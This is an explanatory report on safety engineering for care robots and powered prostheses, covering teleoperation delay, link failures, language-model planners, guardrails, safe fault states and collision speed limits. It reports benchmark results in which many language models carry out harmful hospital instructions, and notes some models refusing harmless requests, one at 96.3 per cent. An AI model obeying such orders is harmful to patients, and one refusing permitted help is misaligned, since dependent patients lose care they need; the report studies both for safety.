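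The humanoid that Atar and colleagues tested has a feature that could prevent the jump. Its operator uses a foot pedal as a clutch. The software stores the positions of the operator's hand and the robot's hand, and afterwards copies only the change:

robot position = stored robot position + (hand position − stored hand position)

If the software stored both positions again after every interruption, the arm would resume from where it had stopped.

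### Why force feedback can become unstable

People who rely on sight alone use up to 50 per cent more force than they need, according to Abayazid (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*. Force feedback is an obvious remedy. Motors in the operator's handle reproduce the force that the robot meets, so that a firm belly feels firm. If the belly acts like a spring, the rule is:

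force on the operator's hand = stiffness × depth of the push

With a delay, the operator's hand feels the force for the depth one round trip earlier. Suppose the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, and the operator pushes 5 centimetres into a springy material at 10 centimetres per second, then comes straight back out at the same speed (made-up figures). The force lags the hand by 1 centimetre of travel, so the handle resists too little on the way in and pushes back too hard for most of the way out.

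Energy is force multiplied by distance. Without the delay, the operator puts 0.625 joules into the handle and gets 0.625 joules back. With it, the operator puts in 0.4 joules and gets back about 0.83. The motors in the handle supply the extra energy, which throws the hand outwards. The operator pushes back, again too late, and the swings can grow until the probe bounces on the patient's skin. According to Abayazid, strong force feedback can become unstable at a delay of some tens of milliseconds, depending on the equipment.

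Passivity-based controllers prevent this by enforcing a limit on energy. A passive system can't give out more energy than the operator has put in, plus whatever it had stored at the start (E₀):

E(t) = ∫ F(τ) · v(τ) dτ ≥ −E₀

Here F is the force the operator applies to the handle, v is the handle's velocity, and E is the running total of energy put in minus energy returned. In the example, E ends at about −0.43 joules, so the link has broken the limit if no energy was stored at the start.

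One common controller keeps this running total and adds damping whenever the total would otherwise fall too low. To remove 0.43 joules over the 5-centimetre outward stroke, the damping must resist the hand with an average force of 8.5 newtons. This reduces the handle's average push from 16.5 newtons to 8, compared with 12.5 for the spring without delay. The link is now stable, but the belly feels about a third softer than it is, and a sonographer who feels too little resistance may press harder.

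Abayazid describes other methods that encode the signals so that delay can't add energy, or that give the controller an energy budget. These methods also trade some realism for stability.

Designers can avoid the problem by not sending the force back to the operator. In the Barcelona system, a force sensor on the arm helps keep the contact steady, and the radiologist sees the pressure as a coloured bar. Staff can set the arm's force range anywhere between 3 and 40 newtons. The upper end is nearly twice the 21 newtons that the simulated bathing benchmark allowed on the abdomen, so a frail patient's safety depends on staff choosing the setting carefully.

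### When the link fails

A robot can detect a broken link by checking for a short message that the operator's console sends at regular intervals. If the robot reacts too soon to a missing message, every brief delay interrupts the work, but waiting longer lets the arm move further without supervision. Slowing the arm as messages start to arrive late is a reasonable compromise.

What the robot should do next depends on the task. In a corridor, it can stop. If it is holding a cup, it should stop moving but keep its grip. If it is pressing a probe into someone's belly, it should ease off, because the force rises if the patient coughs against a rigid arm.

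Ventilation is the hardest of these cases. A robot that stops squeezing the bag leaves the patient without air, so it would have to keep squeezing in rhythm on its own until somebody took over. Atar and colleagues' humanoid delivered 86.7 per cent of breaths at the right volume when it held the mask with one hand and squeezed the bag with the other. But it had trouble keeping the mask sealed, and squeezing the bag achieves little if the mask slips.

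Faults may also occur outside the network. In the first of the five Brazilian operations, a cable came loose at the patient's end, and the remote surgeon lost control although the connection between the hospitals was working. The bedside surgeon took over and finished the last ten minutes without complications. In the Chinese trial, the one failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the operation. A robot should therefore check that commands are reaching its motors, since a working network connection doesn't prove that they are.

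### What should stay on the robot

Large models often need more computing power than a robot can carry, so developers may want to run them in a distant data centre. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando argues for dividing the work by speed and risk. Under this proposal, the data centre can handle planning on timescales of seconds or longer, and a computer in the building checks each plan against local limits. The robot itself handles collision avoidance, force limits and the emergency stop, and makes the final decision on whether to move.

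The delays support this division. A stop command from a data centre takes time to arrive, and never arrives if the network has failed. A force limit on the robot works in either case. In Ando's scheme, a plan from the cloud is only a proposal, with an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds, and a fallback in case a check fails. Half a second may suit an instruction to fetch a cup, but it is too long for direct control of an arm, which can move 12.5 centimetres in that time at 0.25 metres per second. One of the suggested fallbacks, handing over to a remote operator, does not work if the link has failed.

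Keeping safety functions on the robot has drawbacks. These functions depend on the robot's sensors, which may miss a hand under a blanket that a remote nurse would infer from its outline. They can also block something the nurse has good reason to do, such as pressing hard on a bleeding wound. Ando's scheme allows for human approval of some actions, but somebody still has to decide which limits a nurse may override. Ando argues for the design but reports no experiment that tests it.

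### Adjusting a limb over the internet

Clinicians already adjust the Power Knee through a mobile app, and a remote session would let them do so while the wearer is at home. Delay hardly matters because the clinician changes settings instead of controlling the leg's movements, but a bad setting is dangerous because it stays in effect until someone changes it.

The knee in the earlier example held its wearer up with 45 newton metres at a stiffness of 3 newton metres per degree. If the prosthetist lowers the stiffness to 2, the same bend produces only 30 newton metres. The weight of an 80-kilogram person can exert about 40 newton metres on the knee, so it sinks further than the wearer expects. In a clinic, the wearer would have parallel bars to hold and a prosthetist within reach, but at home the prosthetist may be watching through a phone propped on a chair.

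Another risk is that the connection drops during a transfer and leaves the leg with a mixture of old and new settings. The leg should receive and check all the new settings before switching to them all together, while the wearer is sitting down. It could also go back to the old settings if the wearer doesn't confirm the new ones within a few minutes.

Remote access saves wearers a long journey, and one manufacturer has used it to correct a recalled prosthetic knee. There seems to be much less evidence on how often remote adjustments go wrong than there is on remote ultrasound.

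### Securing the link

An intruder who can send commands to a care robot can move its arms, and one who can only listen may still see a patient undressed. The basic defences are the same as for other sensitive systems:

- Authentication makes the operator and the robot each prove who they are before the robot accepts a command.
- Encryption hides the pictures and commands from anyone who intercepts them. The Saskatchewan service encrypts its data and sends it over an ordinary internet connection, according to CKOM, a regional news outlet.
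- Integrity checks reveal whether someone has altered a message. Time stamps and serial numbers stop an intruder from recording a genuine command and sending it again later.
- Logs record who was in control at each moment, which commands arrived and what the robot did. Ando would also record the version of any learned model involved.

None of these keeps the link open if somebody jams it or floods it with traffic, so the robot's response to a lost connection is a defence against attacks as well as accidental faults such as loose cables.

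Some of the hardest questions concern people who have permission to connect. *Living with a robot at home* (2026) describes 20 video-call robots in five Canadian care homes, often kept in residents' rooms. Relatives could start a call and drive the robot without help from staff, and residents, who included people with dementia, didn't have to do anything. This is convenient for families who live far away. But a correct password shows only that the caller is allowed to use the robot, so a relative could still connect while the resident is getting dressed.

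### Who is responsible at the bedside?

In telesurgery, responsibility usually stays with the team with the patient. *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* (2026) describes the Japan Surgical Society's 2022 default, under which the local surgeons and their hospital answer for the overall outcome. If they want to share responsibility with the remote surgeon, they must put the division in writing before the operation. The Japan Surgical Society's *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (2026) calls for a checklist, a separate means of emergency contact such as a mobile phone, and clinical engineers on both teams.

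The Brazilian team rehearsed the handover before its first patient. The remote surgeon decided when to give up control, using judgement instead of a fixed limit on delay, and the two sites confirmed the change aloud. The procedure worked when the cable came loose, but it depended on a bedside surgeon who could finish the operation alone.

In remote ultrasound, the assistant beside the patient could end an examination but not complete it. The assistants in Saskatchewan had one hour of training, and those in Barcelona learned how to run the system and press the emergency stop. This is acceptable for ultrasound, because the assistant can lift the probe away and the patient can come back another day. It would be a poor arrangement for a robot that is halfway through moving someone from a bed to a chair. The person at the bedside would need the skill and strength to finish the transfer, and the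 authority to stop the robot without asking the operator.

In an isolation room, even the assistant is absent, since the purpose of the robot is to keep staff out. If something goes wrong, the nearest nurse may need several minutes to put on protective clothing. Until then, only the remote operator can respond, and the operator may have just lost the connection. Robots in such rooms should therefore be given only jobs that are safe to abandon partway. Most of what TRINA did well, such as carrying trays and removing linen, meets that condition, but lifting a patient's arm does not.

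## Can a language model safely decide what a care robot does?

A robot that loses its remote operator, or never had one, needs another way to choose its next action. Developers increasingly want a language model to make that choice. The model can act on requests that nobody wrote a rule for, which is useful on a ward, where people phrase the same request in many ways. It can also misinterpret a request, or carry out one that the robot should have refused.

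### Calling skills or moving joints

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot to run a bath, "nice and toasty". A robot can turn that request into movement in two main ways.

In one design, the language model acts as a planner. Engineers give it a list of skills, which are ready-made routines such as going to a named place or picking up a named object. The model outputs the skills to use and their settings, and other software carries out each skill. For the bath, it might call "go to bathroom" and then "fill bath, 38 degrees".

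The alternative is a vision-language-action model, which outputs the robot's movements directly. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers often make one by taking a model that already handles pictures and text and training it further on demonstrations by robots.

A planner's output is much easier to check before the robot moves. "Fill bath, 60 degrees" is a line of text, and a simple rule can reject any temperature above a safe limit, however the model arrived at it. The log also keeps a record of the model's instructions. But the plan doesn't show how well the robot will carry out each skill, such as whether its arm will hit the resident while reaching for the tap.

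A vision-language-action model outputs numbers that describe movements of the arm and gripper. Software can check these movements for speed and reach, but the numbers don't include the temperature of the bath water. The robot would need a thermometer in the bath to detect that the water is too hot or too cold. However, the model isn't limited to skills that somebody prepared in advance.

Letting a model control a robot directly seems to matter more as models improve. In tests of earlier language models, the AI company Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a different result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25 per cent of trials on a simple test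 when it chose from predefined motions, and in 90 per cent on a harder test when it controlled the arms directly from what the cameras showed. This was a small test by a company that sells AI services, but if the result holds more widely, developers will be tempted to use direct control, which is harder to check than a set of predefined motions.

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose language model, so it doesn't fit either arrangement neatly. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Models like this often control a robot by writing code as they go. An engineer can read the code, but if the model writes a new program for every request, the arm will move before anyone has reviewed it.

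### What the models can do so far

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each language model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

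The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. Astra succeeded every time at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and they put no laundry in the washing machine. A care robot would need to do both jobs. None of the ten tasks involved touching a person.

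Results on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent of attempts at 16 tasks on two-armed robots, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6 per cent two months earlier. The newer model also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on another benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. A patient who asks for a drink won't want to wait half an hour. Playground expects the model to complete nine in ten, in about three minutes each, if the pace of improvement since September holds for another year.

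Even a 90 per cent success rate would be poor for a machine that works around frail people all day. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot with a 99 per cent success rate would still make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements.

*A Survey of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies from 2023 to 2025. Most of the robots used a language model for conversation, coaching or passing on information. Robots that gave physical help were less common, and they usually chose from a narrow set of actions with explicit safeguards.

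Most of the studies measured whether people found the robot acceptable and easy to use. One hospital team improved its waiting-room robot, partly by adding a language model, and the robot's acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30. Few studies measured any effect on health. The survey ends before the models that did best in the robot tests came out, so physical help may soon make up a larger share.

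### Instructions that a robot should refuse

The more a robot can do, the more dangerous it is if it obeys anyone in the room. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models as planners for a simulated mobile manipulator. Each model received a list of 11 skills and a description of a hospital room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. It then received one harmful instruction and could either call a skill or refuse.

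The 270 instructions covered nine types of misconduct, including delays to emergency care, breaches of privacy, rough handling and interference with medical devices. Another language model, GPT-5.4, checked each response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, and a response counted as a violation if GPT-5.4 found that it broke at least one principle.

| Models | Number of models | Violation rate |
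|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 54.4% (mean) |
| Proprietary | 26 | 23.7% (median) |
| Open-weight | 46 | 72.8% (median) |
| The worst, with the ordinary prompt | 17 | 90.1% (mean) |
| The worst, with a protective prompt | 17 | 84.6% (mean) |

The best single model had a violation rate of 6.3 per cent, or 17 of the 270 instructions. Newer models generally did better, as did larger ones among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open-weight models mostly did worse than proprietary ones. This is a problem for hospitals because privacy rules may stop them from sending patient data to an outside company, leaving them with open-weight models they can run on their own computers.

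Models were better at refusing instructions to steal or cause obvious destruction than instructions to delay emergency care or change medical devices. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the second kind look more like ordinary clinical orders. A nurse may have a good reason to change a device's settings, and the wording alone doesn't show whether the speaker is a nurse. Developers could avoid much of this problem by not giving the robot any skill that operates medical equipment. For other sensitive skills, they could require a member of staff to log in.

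Extra training on medical material made no significant difference overall. Of the 14 medical models in the study, seven had lower violation rates than the general models they came from and seven didn't, which is what chance would produce. This isn't very surprising, because such training mainly rewards a model for answering medical questions well, which is a different skill from refusing a bad order.

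The protective prompt told the model to behave responsibly, once before the conversation and again after the instruction. It lowered the violation rate in 15 of the 17 worst models, but by an average of only 5.5 percentage points. It also made one small medical model useless by raising its refusal rate for harmless instructions from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent.

Refusing harmless instructions is also a safety problem, because a patient who depends on the robot may have nobody else to fetch a drink. The researchers rewrote every harmful instruction as a harmless one, and the models refused an average of 11.9 per cent of the harmless versions. Some models with low violation rates refused far more, including Claude Opus 4.6, which refused 33.5 per cent.

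These rates describe plans that no robot carried out. A single AI judge scored the responses, though the researchers checked 45 of them by hand and broadly agreed with it. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, which may have made some models look worse than they would be in use. However, every instruction was direct, and a person who argued with the robot or disguised the request might get a model to comply more often. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, so it doesn't show how well current models refuse. It does show that developers can't assume a model will refuse because it is large, is designed for medicine or has been given a polite reminder.

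### Checking a spoken request before the arm moves

Separate software can check the model's output, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the model's judgement. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a prototype that does this for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A laptop sends sound to a language model in the cloud only after it detects a wake phrase, so that private conversations aren't uploaded.

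The language model turns the user's request into a short form with six fields. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", it fills in the cup as the target and a position near the mouth as the destination. If the user says only "bring that", the system asks what "that" refers to. The model should not produce a form when the user is speaking to a caregiver.

Rule-based software then checks, in this order, that:

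- the form matches a function that the system supports
- the target and destination are present and clear
- a trained routine exists for the task, and the task is authorised
- the controller is ready, the target is visible and nobody has interrupted
- the step size, speed and reach are within set limits

In VoiceGuard, a planner chooses the task and, if the form passes, a small vision-language-action model moves the arm to carry it out. The team trained a separate version of this model for each pair of target and destination, using 50 demonstrations by a human operator. Each version receives a fixed instruction from its training, not the user's words, so unusual phrasing can't cause unusual movements.

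The laptop detects the word "stop" and halts the arm directly, so stopping works even if the network or the language model has failed.

In the team's tests, the system handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly, including 20 that were ambiguous or meant for someone else. The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most of the failures were missed grasps, and success varied with the lighting and background. In the stop tests, the arm stopped all 20 times, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds, but 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

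The 210 milliseconds start when the user has finished saying "stop". If the user takes 200 milliseconds to react and 300 to say the word (the second figure is a guess), an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel about 18 centimetres between something going wrong and the arm halting. That could easily be the whole distance between a cup and a face. Xiao and Cossovich don't report how much delay the language model and the checks add before the arm starts, but a delay then is much less dangerous.

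One of the researchers spoke all 60 commands, and no wheelchair user has tried the system yet. A study with wheelchair users was under ethics review in November 2026.

### A reflex for the word "stop"

*Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely* (Muntean, Leba and Ionica, 2026) describes a stricter system, built for a voice-controlled arm. It accepts only nine commands: seven movements of the shoulder, elbow and wrist, plus "rest" and "stop". The paper compares the system to the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface before the brain has processed the pain.

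Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, and the software uses a list of known errors to correct some mistakes, such as "four arm" for "forearm" or "cheese" for "cease". It then looks for words that mean stop or rest. If it finds one, it acts at once and ignores everything else in the sentence. Otherwise, a small language model picks one of the nine commands. A set of fixed rules called the Gatekeeper blocks the command if the model's confidence is too low, or if the joint would move too fast or past its natural range.

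In an earlier version, the language model could overrule a stop word. Given "stop moving the shoulder up", for example, it would raise the shoulder. This kind of error occurred in 25 of 218 test sentences (11.5 per cent), but in none when the stop words were checked first. That result follows from the design, because a word on the stop list always overrides the language model. The design doesn't help if the speech recognition mishears the stop word and the repair list doesn't include that error.

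Fourteen Romanian speakers tested the system in English, on a simulated arm. On average, it blocked 22.5 per cent of a speaker's attempts. Most blocked attempts were incomplete or garbled by the speech recognition, and the team estimates that the rules wrongly blocked 2.02 per cent of clear commands. Across all 2,705 attempts, 68.2 per cent led to a movement that the team could confirm as correct. With a system that accepted only exact phrases, the figure would have been 3.9 per cent.

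Two of the paper's most impressive figures need careful interpretation. The system rejected all 366 fragments of unrelated speech, but the team found those fragments by searching the list of blocked attempts, so the result had to be 100 per cent. The language model chose the right movement in 1,846 of 1,847 cases, but the team judged this from the same transcript the model had received. If the speech recognition had transcribed "up" as "down", a movement down would have counted as correct.

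There is little live evidence on stopping, because only five of the 2,705 live attempts triggered the stop rule. If a user asks the arm to stop in words that aren't on the rule's list, the language model has to recognise the request. In a written test, it misclassified 40 of 200 stop phrases as "rest". "Stop" freezes the arm, while "rest" sends it back to its starting position, which could drag it across whatever the user was worried about.

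The language model adds about 22 milliseconds. The paper's figure of 2.5 seconds for the whole process is a fixed allowance, not a measurement, so the real delay before a stop is unknown. It is probably longer than VoiceGuard's, because the speech recognition waits for 0.3 seconds of silence before it treats a sentence as finished. Someone who panics and keeps shouting might have to pause before the arm stops.

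Voice control also excludes some of the people who most need a robot arm. The participants had no arm impairments, yet the speech recognition made many errors with them, which the team attributes to their accents, a strict noise filter and rare anatomical terms. ALS often slurs speech, so the system might block most requests from a patient on a ward like the one in Milan and miss some calls to stop. Such a user would need another way to halt the arm, for example a switch operated by a small head movement.

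### Separate guardrails and the harms they miss

Kim and colleagues argue that any robot controlled by a large learned model needs safety modules of this sort, separate from the model. Training can make a model behave better on average, but with training alone, nothing stops the robot from carrying out a bad decision. A single external check isn't enough either, because software that prevents collisions can't tell when handing somebody a knife is dangerous, and a language model that might recognise the danger is too slow to prevent a collision.

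One proposal is to use two gates. A decision gate checks each plan before the robot starts, and can reject it or prompt the user to clarify the request. An action gate checks every movement command and changes any that would exceed a physical limit, such as a maximum force. Monitoring software supplies both gates with risk estimates. The robot's main model must not be able to bypass either gate, and engineers should be able to test and update each part separately.

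The gates also have to work together. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. Instead, the monitoring software could raise the minimum distance from the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the action gate could slow the robot and steer it to a safer place to put the pan down. Cornell's E²-CARE system is similar in that its language model proposes limits and a filter applies them to each movement.

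Kim and colleagues make a good case that each type of check misses something, but they report no experiment showing that the combination catches enough. They acknowledge that a decision gate using a language model may make the same mistakes as the planner, because the two may have learned from much the same data. They also acknowledge that large models take time to respond. A two-second check before the robot sets off is a short delay, but an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel half a metre during the same check. They suggest that the action gate should make the robot more cautious while it waits for an answer.

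A more basic objection is that some harms depend on information that none of the modules receives. Suppose a patient asks VoiceGuard for a cup. The request passes all five checks whether the cup holds cool water or just-boiled tea. It also passes if the patient has an operation in an hour and mustn't drink anything. Adding a language model as a judge would help only if its input included information about the tea or the operation.

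An action that looks helpful can also cause harm. A robot tidying a bedside table might move the call button to a shelf, leaving a patient who can't get out of bed with no way to call a nurse. The arm touches nobody, and the plan "move small object to shelf" seems reasonable.

Kim and colleagues could fairly reply that this is a reason to add more modules, because engineers can add a check without retraining the robot's main model. Some of the missing facts are easy to supply. Hospitals already record which patients mustn't eat or drink, and a fixed rule based on this record could block the cup without a language model. The call button could have a tag that the robot always recognises. But somebody has to think of each danger first, and the supposed advantage of a language model was that it could handle requests nobody had planned for.

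## What should the machine do when it detects a fault?

The safe state of a prosthesis or care robot, meaning the condition it moves to when it detects a fault, depends on what it is doing at that moment. An industrial robot arm can usually stop, but a prosthetic leg or a robot holding a patient can't safely switch off. Freezing isn't always safe either, because a knee that locks while the foot is swinging can trip its wearer.

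### Safe states for legs

According to the manual for a computer-controlled joint made by Ottobock, a German manufacturer, the joint enters a safety mode when it detects a critical fault, such as a lost sensor signal. In this mode, it strongly resists bending but straightens easily. A knee that behaves this way holds the wearer up if the foot is on the ground, and still lets the shin move forward and straighten before the foot lands if the leg is swinging. The wearer can walk a little, but the knee hardly bends on later steps, so they have to raise the hip to keep the toe off the ground.

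The switch can itself cause a fall. The manual for Ottobock's C Brace, a leg brace, warns that the wearer may fall because the resistance changes unexpectedly. Ottobock's devices beep and vibrate immediately before they switch, but the warning may come too late for the wearer to react.

A hydraulic knee can resist bending without a battery, because a valve only has to restrict the flow of oil. The *genium x4 microprocessor manual* describes a safety mode for sensor errors and an empty battery. A motor, however, generally needs power to hold a load. Össur warns in an older Power Knee manual that after some technical faults the motor will shut down and the knee will provide only limited support. Össur's Symbionic Leg can't support its wearer in stance without power, and the company recommends locking the knee straight by hand, which helps someone who is standing still but not someone halfway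 down a staircase.

A powered leg should therefore have a brake that works without the battery. One option is to connect the motor's windings to each other when the power fails, so that the motor resists being turned. This slows a collapse but can't hold the knee still. Users also benefit from practice, and Össur's *Power Knee Fitting Guidelines* include walking on level ground without power.

### Safe states for other moments

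| Machine and moment | Danger if it simply switches off | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Powered leg, foot on the ground | The knee folds | Resist bending, straighten freely |
| Powered leg, foot swinging | The knee stays bent and the toe catches | Let the knee straighten, then resist bending before the foot lands |
| Prosthetic hand holding a cup | The fingers may open | Keep the grip, with a manual release |
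| Robot arm carrying a cup | The arm sags and spills the drink | Slow to a halt, with the cup level |
| Robot arm supporting a patient's limb | The limb drops, or the brakes trap it | Hold the weight, yield to a push, and lower the limb slowly when a carer confirms |
| Robot driving | The base rolls on or tips over | Brake gently enough to stay upright, then hold the wheels |

Ottobock's manuals support the response given for a leg in stance. The other responses are based on engineering judgement, and a designer would have to check each one on the actual machine.

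Emergency stops need the same care. Some cut the power at once, some brake under control before cutting it, and some hold the machine still with the power on. HoLLiE's four buttons cut the power, which suits a robot that is driving or carrying laundry. A robot holding up a patient's leg should normally keep its power on, but this works only if the motors and their software are functioning properly. It also needs a mechanical release so that staff can free a trapped patient if the motors or software fail.

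### Handing over to a simpler controller

The standard arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, uses two controllers. A complex learned controller runs the machine in normal use, and a runtime monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly checked backup when the machine crosses a limit. Engineers must show that the monitor switches in time and that the backup can recover from whatever state the network has left the machine in, but they don't have to prove that the network always behaves well.

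The designer first has to decide what to monitor. Useful checks include whether the sensor readings are plausible, whether forces and joint speeds are within limits, and whether the learned controller is still sending commands on time. The monitor should use different sensors from the controller where possible. If the load cell in Shim and colleagues' leg stuck near zero, the controller and a monitor reading the same load cell would both register the foot as in the air. A second sensor in the foot could reveal the error.

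The monitor also has to switch while the backup can still recover. For a folding knee, the limit is:

latest switching angle = largest recoverable angle − bending speed × delay

Suppose the backup can support the wearer until the knee is bent 30 degrees, the knee is folding at 200 degrees per second, and detection and braking take 50 milliseconds (made-up figures). The knee bends another 10 degrees in that time, so the monitor must act by 20 degrees. But a knee can bend that far in ordinary walking, and it bends much further when the wearer sits down. The monitor therefore has to use speed and load as well as angle, and be able to recognise sitting.

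The handover should be smooth, because a sudden change in torque can unbalance the wearer. One way is to fade out the difference between the two controllers:

torque = backup torque + (last trusted torque − backup torque) × e^(−t/T)

Here t is the time since the switch and T sets how quickly the difference fades. With a last trusted torque of 45 newton metres, a backup torque of 25 and a T of 50 milliseconds, the torque falls to about 32 newton metres after 50 milliseconds and 28 after 100. The formula uses the last trusted torque because blending in the learned controller's current output would keep part of the fault. The backup should run continuously in the background so that it is already at the right phase of the stride when it takes over.

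The conditions for returning to the learned controller need to be stricter than those for leaving it, or the leg could switch back and forth several times in one step. Ottobock's device stays in safety mode until someone fixes the error or resets the device by plugging in the battery charger and unplugging it, so it won't switch back mid-step.

### Filtering commands

A safety filter intervenes earlier and leaves the learned controller in charge. In the filter of Cornell's E²-CARE system, the margin h is a spare distance. More generally, a barrier function h(x) can measure any margin that depends on x, the state of the robot and its surroundings. The safe set contains every state in which

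h(x) ≥ 0

and the filter accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. In the fastest approach this allows, h shrinks according to

h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

which gets ever closer to zero but never falls below it. If h is the spare distance between an arm and a patient, and it starts at 20 centimetres with α at 2 per second, at least 2.7 centimetres remain after one second.

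As with E²-CARE, the guarantee fails if the state estimate is wrong. Designers can subtract from h the largest error they expect, but this doesn't help if the camera misses a hand altogether. This margin also leaves the robot less room to work. For example, a robot that must stay at least 5 centimetres from a patient can't wash them.

An error in speed also matters. With 10 centimetres to spare and the same α, the filter lets the arm approach at 20 centimetres per second. If the patient reaches towards the arm at 30 centimetres per second and the filter treats them as stationary, the gap starts to close at 50 centimetres per second. This breaks the condition, although the software calculates that it holds.

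Touch causes a different problem. As Zhang, Dai and colleagues explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a robot's dynamics change abruptly when it makes contact, so a single barrier function often stops being valid. For example, let h be a force limit of 35 newtons minus the measured force, and let the patient's forearm push back with 40 newtons for every millimetre of compression. While the robot's hand is in the air, the force stays at zero and the filter allows any speed. At the first touch, the condition becomes

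speed ≤ α × (35 − force) / 40

in millimetres per second. If α is 10 per second, the limit is suddenly about 9 millimetres per second, and no arm can brake to that speed instantly. The robot has to be moving slowly before it touches anyone.

### How fast may a robot touch someone?

For industrial robots that work beside people, the usual answer comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive its speed limit from a simple collision. A robot of mass m_R moving at speed v hits a stationary body part of mass m_H, and the flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is

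v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought to the collision. The missing energy is in the spring, where it equals F²/2k for a force F:

½μv² = F²/2k, with μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Setting F to the largest acceptable force and solving for v gives the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for each part of the body. The forearm has a force limit of 160 newtons, a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 2 kilograms. For the robot, the specification counts half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load counts as 9 kilograms, so μ is 1.64 kilograms and

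v = 160 / √(1.64 × 40,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second

This assumes that the forearm can recoil. If it is lying against a bed rail, it can't, and Zanella and colleagues treat this case as a body part of infinite mass. Then μ is the robot's full 9 kilograms and the limit drops to 0.27 metres per second. The same robot has very different limits elsewhere on the body:

| Body part | Force limit | Speed limit if free to recoil | Speed limit if trapped |
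|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 0.68 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 0.41 m/s | 0.37 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

These speeds are based on the force limits for sustained contact. The specification allows at least twice as much force in the first half second, which would double the speeds. However, it doesn't allow any impact to the head or neck, according to Fraunhofer IFF's *head toe biomechanical thresholds protect robot operators against injuries*, so a feeding robot that reaches for the mouth should be slower than the table suggests.

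The robot's mass is also only an estimate. Zanella and colleagues warn that using half the moving mass is often too cautious, but that in some arm positions this estimate is too low and allows an unsafe speed.

A robot that stops on contact still needs a speed limit. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that robots that detect contact from their motor currents react too slowly to reduce the first spike of force much. Padding with built-in touch sensing works better because it also cushions the blow. In a clamping test described in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), connecting such a skin to the emergency stop made 0.45 metres per second acceptable, where the formula allowed 0.13.

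### Whose pain sets the limits?

The force limits were made for workers, and the people tested were much healthier than most patients. For DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the University of Mainz pressed a small plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 people, who pushed a button when they began to feel pain. The specification's pressure limits come from these tests. Its force limits, which the speed formula uses, have weaker support. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call them preliminary because they are estimates from earlier literature.

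Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people aged 16 to 67, excluding anyone whose health might cause complications. For slow squeezing by a blunt object, they proposed limits of 100 newtons on the forearm muscle and 60 on the abdomen, well below the specification's 160 and 110. Using 100 newtons would lower the speed limit for a trapped forearm from 0.27 to 0.17 metres per second. The proposed limits are at the 75th percentile, so about three quarters of the group would already have felt some pain.

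A healthy worker who feels pain still has a margin before injury, because early studies suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain starts. Frail patients may have much less. Their pain thresholds don't show how much, since age can raise or lower them. *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception* reports that older adults felt pain at about 20 per cent less pressure than younger ones at the heel, but at about 18 per cent more over the sacrum, at the base of the spine. Someone with a higher threshold may notice harmful pressure later.

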